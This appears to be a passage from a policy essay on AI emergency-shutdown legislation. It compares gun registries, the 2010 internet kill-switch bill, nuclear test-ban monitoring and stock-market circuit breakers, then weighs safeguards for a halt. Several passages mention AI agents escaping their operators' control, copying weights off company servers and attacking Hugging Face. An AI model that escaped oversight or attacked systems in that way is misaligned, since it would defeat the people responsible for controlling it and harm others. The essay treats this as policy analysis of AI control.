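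The 1986 act also contains the critics' best example. Owners of machine guns had been registering them with the federal government since 1934. The act closed that register to new weapons, so civilians can now own only machine guns that were lawfully registered by the day it passed. The register made the ban easy to run, because officials only had to stop accepting entries. New York City went further, registering rifles and shotguns from 1967, banning many semi-automatic ones in 1991, and using its records to write to their owners.

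These are real slippery slopes, though the federal one took 52 years and let existing owners keep their guns. Canada went the other way. A 1995 law required owners to register rifles and shotguns, but in 2012 Canada abolished the requirement and destroyed most of the records. The registry made a ban easier in each place, as Eugene Volokh's account predicts, but whether a ban followed depended on how many people owned the guns and how much they cared. Very few companies train frontier models today, just as very few Americans owned machine guns in 1986.

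### The internet kill switch of 2010

In June 2010, U.S. Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010*. Lieberman called the internet "a necessity of modern life" that was under constant attack (*Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, 2010). The bill would have let the President declare a national cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, to take emergency measures. Opponents and reporters called this power an internet kill switch.

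The sponsors hated the name, and their fact sheet, *Myth v Reality* (2011), describes a power with many limits. An emergency would last 30 days at a time and could go beyond 120 days only with Congress's approval. The President would have to choose the "least disruptive means feasible", could not take over the infrastructure, and would have to notify Congress in advance or explain why that had been impossible. *New Cybersecurity Legislation Introduced* (2010), from the privacy group EPIC, adds that emergency measures could not override the laws on wiretapping and foreign surveillance.

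On paper, this emergency power was more tightly limited than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, whose shutdown orders have no end date, but it still failed. Reason attributes its failure partly to fears that government control over the internet would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Timing also hurt it. ProPublica's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010) gives the bill's last major action as 15 December, when the committee sent it to the full Senate, and that Congress ended less than three weeks later. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, and American senators did not want to be compared with its president, Hosni Mubarak.

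The sponsors tried again that February with a bill stating that no federal official could shut down the internet, but it failed too. A 2012 successor without the emergency power won a vote 52 to 46 but needed 60 votes, and it fell short largely because business groups disliked its security standards. So fear of a kill switch can't fully explain why the bills failed.

Nobody ever held the power the 2010 bill offered, so the case can't show whether it would have stayed limited. But refusing the new power left the old ones in place. The Communications Act already lets the President close wire communications during a war or a threat of war, without the bill's 30-day limit or its vote after 120 days. Lawyers disagree about how far that power extends to the modern internet. An administration that tested it would have faced fewer written limits than under the 2010 bill, much as the Commerce Department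 faced few when it used export law against Anthropic.

### Seismologists and the test ban

In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and outlined a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, but their talks on a permanent ban stalled over how many inspections each would allow, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, mainly because the three countries couldn't agree on how to check them.

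A disarmament conference in Geneva returned to the problem in 1976 and, on Sweden's initiative, set up a group of seismologists. Their 1978 report proposed a network of about 50 stations that would share data. The group worked through most of the 1980s while nobody was negotiating a full ban, and ran worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Formal talks began in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, plus sensors for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

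In this case, building the means for a ban helped bring it about. Negotiators could adopt a design that scientists from many of their countries had already tested, instead of arguing about seismology for years. But the political will came from other changes. The Cold War ended, Moscow announced a moratorium in 1991, and Congress imposed one on American tests in 1992. Without those changes, the seismologists might have gone on running trials indefinitely.

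People who think a halt to frontier AI would be a disaster can fairly cite this case, since the signers of the July letter want verification tools for much the same reason. But it is a poor example of stealth. The seismologists worked for a disarmament conference, and the network's purpose was public knowledge. Each country also had to decide separately whether to accept the ban. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, when the monitoring system was already designed and under construction. Some senators doubted that the system could detect small tests.

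The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force because all 44 countries on a list must ratify it, and several have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations have operated for decades without the binding ban they were built to verify, and they recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Nearly every country has nonetheless stopped testing in the meantime.

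### Circuit breakers

After the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading for a fixed time when prices fall by a set amount. Today, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, a broader index, stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Because the rules set when each halt starts and ends, no official has to decide whether an emergency has begun or is over.

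The circuit-breaker rule stopped trading four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each halt was triggered by the 7% threshold and lasted 15 minutes, though prices fell further by the close on three of the four days. Some investors and commentators wanted the exchanges shut until the panic passed, but officials kept them open. The circuit breaker may have helped officials refuse by giving people a pause without a closure, but nobody can know that. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the exchanges closed for four trading days, although no price threshold had been reached.

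The first thresholds were set in points. In 1988, a fall of 250 points, enough for the first halt, was about 12%. Prices rose so much that by October 1997 a new, higher trigger of 350 points was only 4.5%. The market hit it on 27 October, reopened, hit the next trigger and closed early, down about 7%. Regulators switched to percentages the next year, after ten years and one unnecessary closure. Andreessen Horowitz has complained about the same fault in fixed computing thresholds.

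China's attempt went worse. In January 2016 it introduced trading halts at falls of 5% and 7%, the second of which closed the market for the day. The triggers were badly chosen and could themselves cause halts, because traders rushed to sell before the market closed. It closed early on the first day and again on the fourth, after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

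The comparison with AI is weakest on what triggers a halt. Everyone can see a share's price and agree on how far it has fallen, but nobody has a comparable number for how close an AI system is to escaping control.

### What a preparedness law could borrow

Seven safeguards follow from these cases. Each makes a halt harder to misuse but would also somewhat hinder a halt that proved necessary.

| Safeguard | Version of the charge it answers | Cost to a warranted halt |
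|---|---|---|
| A separate vote in Congress to halt | Slope, and disguise in part | High if the vote must come first, low if it is needed only to extend a halt |
| Narrow written triggers | Slope | Moderate: they miss dangers that nobody foresaw |
| An expiry date | Slope | Low, unless a long danger meets a deadlocked Congress |
| Fast court review | Slope, and capture in part | Low after an order starts, high before it |
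| Limits on the use of registry data | Slope | High if absolute, low if Congress can lift them |
| A switch that only the company can use | Slope | High if the company refuses or hasn't noticed |
| Stated conditions for restarting | Slope, and de facto ban in part | Low, if someone can check the conditions |

Most of these safeguards address the slippery-slope version of the accusation, because they limit what officials can do next. They do little about a mandate that nobody can comply with. An open-weight developer who can't recall downloaded copies needs the wording about control that California added to SB 1047, and court review or an expiry date won't help. The regulatory-capture version also needs a different safeguard, such as thresholds that bind the firms behind the law first.

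#### Who votes, and when

Requiring a separate vote on a halt means that the officials who run the preparation can't order one themselves. The requirement also gives some evidence about motives, since anyone who secretly wanted a moratorium would resist it. The obvious drawback is delay, because a swarm of agents could go on hijacking computers while the Senate debates.

A possible compromise, modeled on the 2010 bill, is to let an official act at once for a short period and let only Congress extend the action. In the invented example used to weigh the slippery slope, the capacity to halt raised the chance of a halt to 0.6 if one was warranted and to 0.10 if it wasn't. Suppose that requiring a vote cuts those chances to 0.5 and 0.03, and nothing else changes. If the chance of needing a halt is 5%, the capacity is worth about 0.24 units without the vote and 0.66 with it. If that chance is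 20%, it is worth 3.36 units without the vote and 2.92 with it.

The two versions are worth the same when the chance of needing a halt is about 12%. People who think a halt is unlikely to be needed should therefore want the vote, while people as worried as MIRI's staff should accept it only if the bill would otherwise fail. The two groups can disagree about the clause without either being dishonest.

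#### Triggers and expiry dates

Shutdown triggers are easier to write for events than for levels of danger. An investigator can confirm that a model's weights have been copied to a server outside the company's control, but a claim that the model poses a catastrophic risk is a forecast. A law could let officials act at once on a short list of confirmable events and require a judge's approval in advance for anything else. The list would still miss some emergencies, because a model about to help someone make a pathogen might not have done anything on it.

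An expiry date can end a particular halt, as the 30-day limit would have done, or it can end the law itself, so that Congress has to vote again to keep the registry or the emergency power. The federal assault weapons ban, passed in 1994, had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. Congress also put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act after the 2001 attacks, but renewed them several times over nearly two decades. An expiry date on a law gives opponents another chance to end it, though they may lose the vote. An expiry date on a halt matters only if someone other than the official who ordered it has to approve the renewal.

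#### Courts

Court review after a shutdown order takes effect need not weaken the halt much, because the model stays off while a judge reviews the order. The two House bills allow some review but set the courts no deadline. American law already sets time limits for other emergency orders. A temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days, and a party can ask to have it lifted sooner. An AI law could likewise require a hearing within, say, seven days, and end the order if none takes place.

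A recent case shows why a company would want this. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic, using a law that officials had reserved for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons. TechRound reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, called the attempt "legally dubious". An official willing to use a procurement law to retaliate might also use a shutdown order that way. The judge's finding suggests that courts can recognise a pretext, at least when it is obvious.

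Courts may also be necessary for a halt to happen at all. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US have a quick, lawful way to cut the electricity to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, and that if companies didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Even a court order might fail, because officials would have to find the machines the system was running on, and in two recent incidents data centres that lost their grid connection kept going on backup power. Requiring advance approval would further delay an already slow process.

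#### Registry data

The 1986 gun law stops officials from collecting the records in one place. A similar AI law could leave records of chips and large training runs with chip sellers and cloud companies, who would answer specific questions in an investigation. Officials would then have to compile a list before they could carry out a general halt.

The harm in not having a list ready depends on how long one would take to compile. Americans own several hundred million guns, but a handful of companies sell most of the advanced chips and rent out most of the large clusters, so officials authorized by a new law might compile a list in weeks. That delay is tolerable if the danger grows slowly, but less so as computing gets cheaper and smaller firms can do what only a few can do now.

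A softer rule would let the government keep the list but use it only to catch smugglers and investigate incidents until Congress voted for a halt. Critics have good reason to distrust this rule, because a new majority in Congress could quickly change how the list is used. In 1942, Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau then supplied data that helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

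#### Restarting

Markets can reopen a set time after a circuit breaker trips because a few minutes' delay is enough, whether or not anyone has fixed anything. An AI halt usually requires a repair. Workable conditions for restarting would name the fault, the test that shows it is gone, and the person who runs the test. After OpenAI restarted its training in October, outside evaluators had not checked its repairs. A condition of this kind would have required that check.

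Conditions for restarting can also be impossible to meet. If a company must prove that its model is safe before restarting it, a halt over one fault becomes a ban on the model. To guard against that, the law could require officials to show after a fixed period why the halt should continue.

### Who should hold the power?

A law could contain all these limits and still give the power to the wrong person. Six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, according to a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, so legislators are under pressure to pass something. Klaassen and Frazier want lawmakers to settle who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The words "if anyone" in their title leave open the possibility that nobody should have the power.

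Their questions are hard to answer separately, because what a switch shuts off determines who can use it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a shutdown can happen at several levels, from chips and power supply to software and the network. At each level someone different has technical control, and it may not be the developer. A cloud company can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network operator can block one address or thousands. Blocking an account may be enough to stop someone misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several companies to act together, with more disruption for everyone else.

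A switch that only the developer can use works when the developer notices a problem and is willing to act. But OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company racing its competitors may prefer not to look. Giving the switch to a public authority raises other problems. Ryoji Morii, who runs Insynergy, told TechRound that officials would abuse a power that was too concentrated, and that a power spread too widely would be useless when it was needed. Mike Litvinenko, another executive TechRound asked, would give companies their own emergency stop and leave formal authority to a public body with technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. A third wanted an independent international authority because he trusted neither governments nor industry. These are business people's opinions, not findings, but they show that people who want a kill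 switch can still disagree about who should control it.

An AI law could copy the way stock exchanges handle circuit breakers. Exchanges operate the breakers themselves under rules that a federal regulator has approved, so they control the switch but don't choose when to use it. An AI developer could likewise hold the switch and have a legal duty to use it when a listed event occurs. Officials could step in only if the company failed to act, and a judge would review their intervention within days. This would address much of the fear of selective abuse, since an administration that disliked a model's answers would have to invent an event before it could intervene. The arrangement would delay a shutdown only slightly when the company is honest and alert, and longer when it isn't. Cloud companies would need a legal duty too, to cover cases where the developer has lost control of copies of the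 model.

### The critic who objects to the capacity itself

Some opponents would reject even this arrangement. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure and undercut American leadership in AI. The Washington Examiner headline went further and claimed that a kill switch would cause doomsday. Safeguards that bind officials, such as required findings, votes or judicial review, wouldn't stop a hacker from switching off a model that a hospital relies on.

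The security objection is strong against chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a message from the authorities. The Clipper chip depended on government agencies holding the keys, and somebody would have similar control over licensed chips. The objection is weaker against H.R. 9917, which leaves the switch with the company. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, so an attacker who gets far enough inside can too. The duty adds some risk if it leads companies to build a faster, more centralized shutdown. Requiring two people on the premises to act could reduce that risk, but would slow the shutdown.

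Adam Thierer's objection to any government-mandated switch over an information technology also goes beyond design. He could accept that every safeguard in the table works today and still expect a later Congress to remove them. Written limits can't rule that out, because a legislature can repeal them. The gun law has faced this distrust for forty years. Dealers who go out of business must send their records to the Bureau, which by 2021 held more than 900 million of them, mostly as digital images that staff could not search by a buyer's name. Government auditors reported in 2016 that the Bureau had broken a related restriction by putting some records together on one server, and it deleted them. Although the safeguard has done what it was meant to do, some members of Congress still complain that the collection amounts to a registry.

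So the answer for this critic is probably no, whatever the law contains. But this objection is no longer about a hidden pause, and it has to address powers the government already has. The Commerce Department needed no new law to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch (Maldonado, 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*). Ted Lieu concluded that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Thierer could conclude instead that Congress should remove the improvised power without replacing it.

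Congress could do that with a short law barring officials from using export controls to switch off a model for Americans. The law would leave the government less able to halt AI than it is now, so advocates of preparedness would have little reason to support it on its own. They might accept it as part of a trade that replaces the government's improvised powers with a narrow, time-limited one. The FRONTIER Act attempts roughly that. Critics who refuse the trade on principle would leave the export rules as they are.
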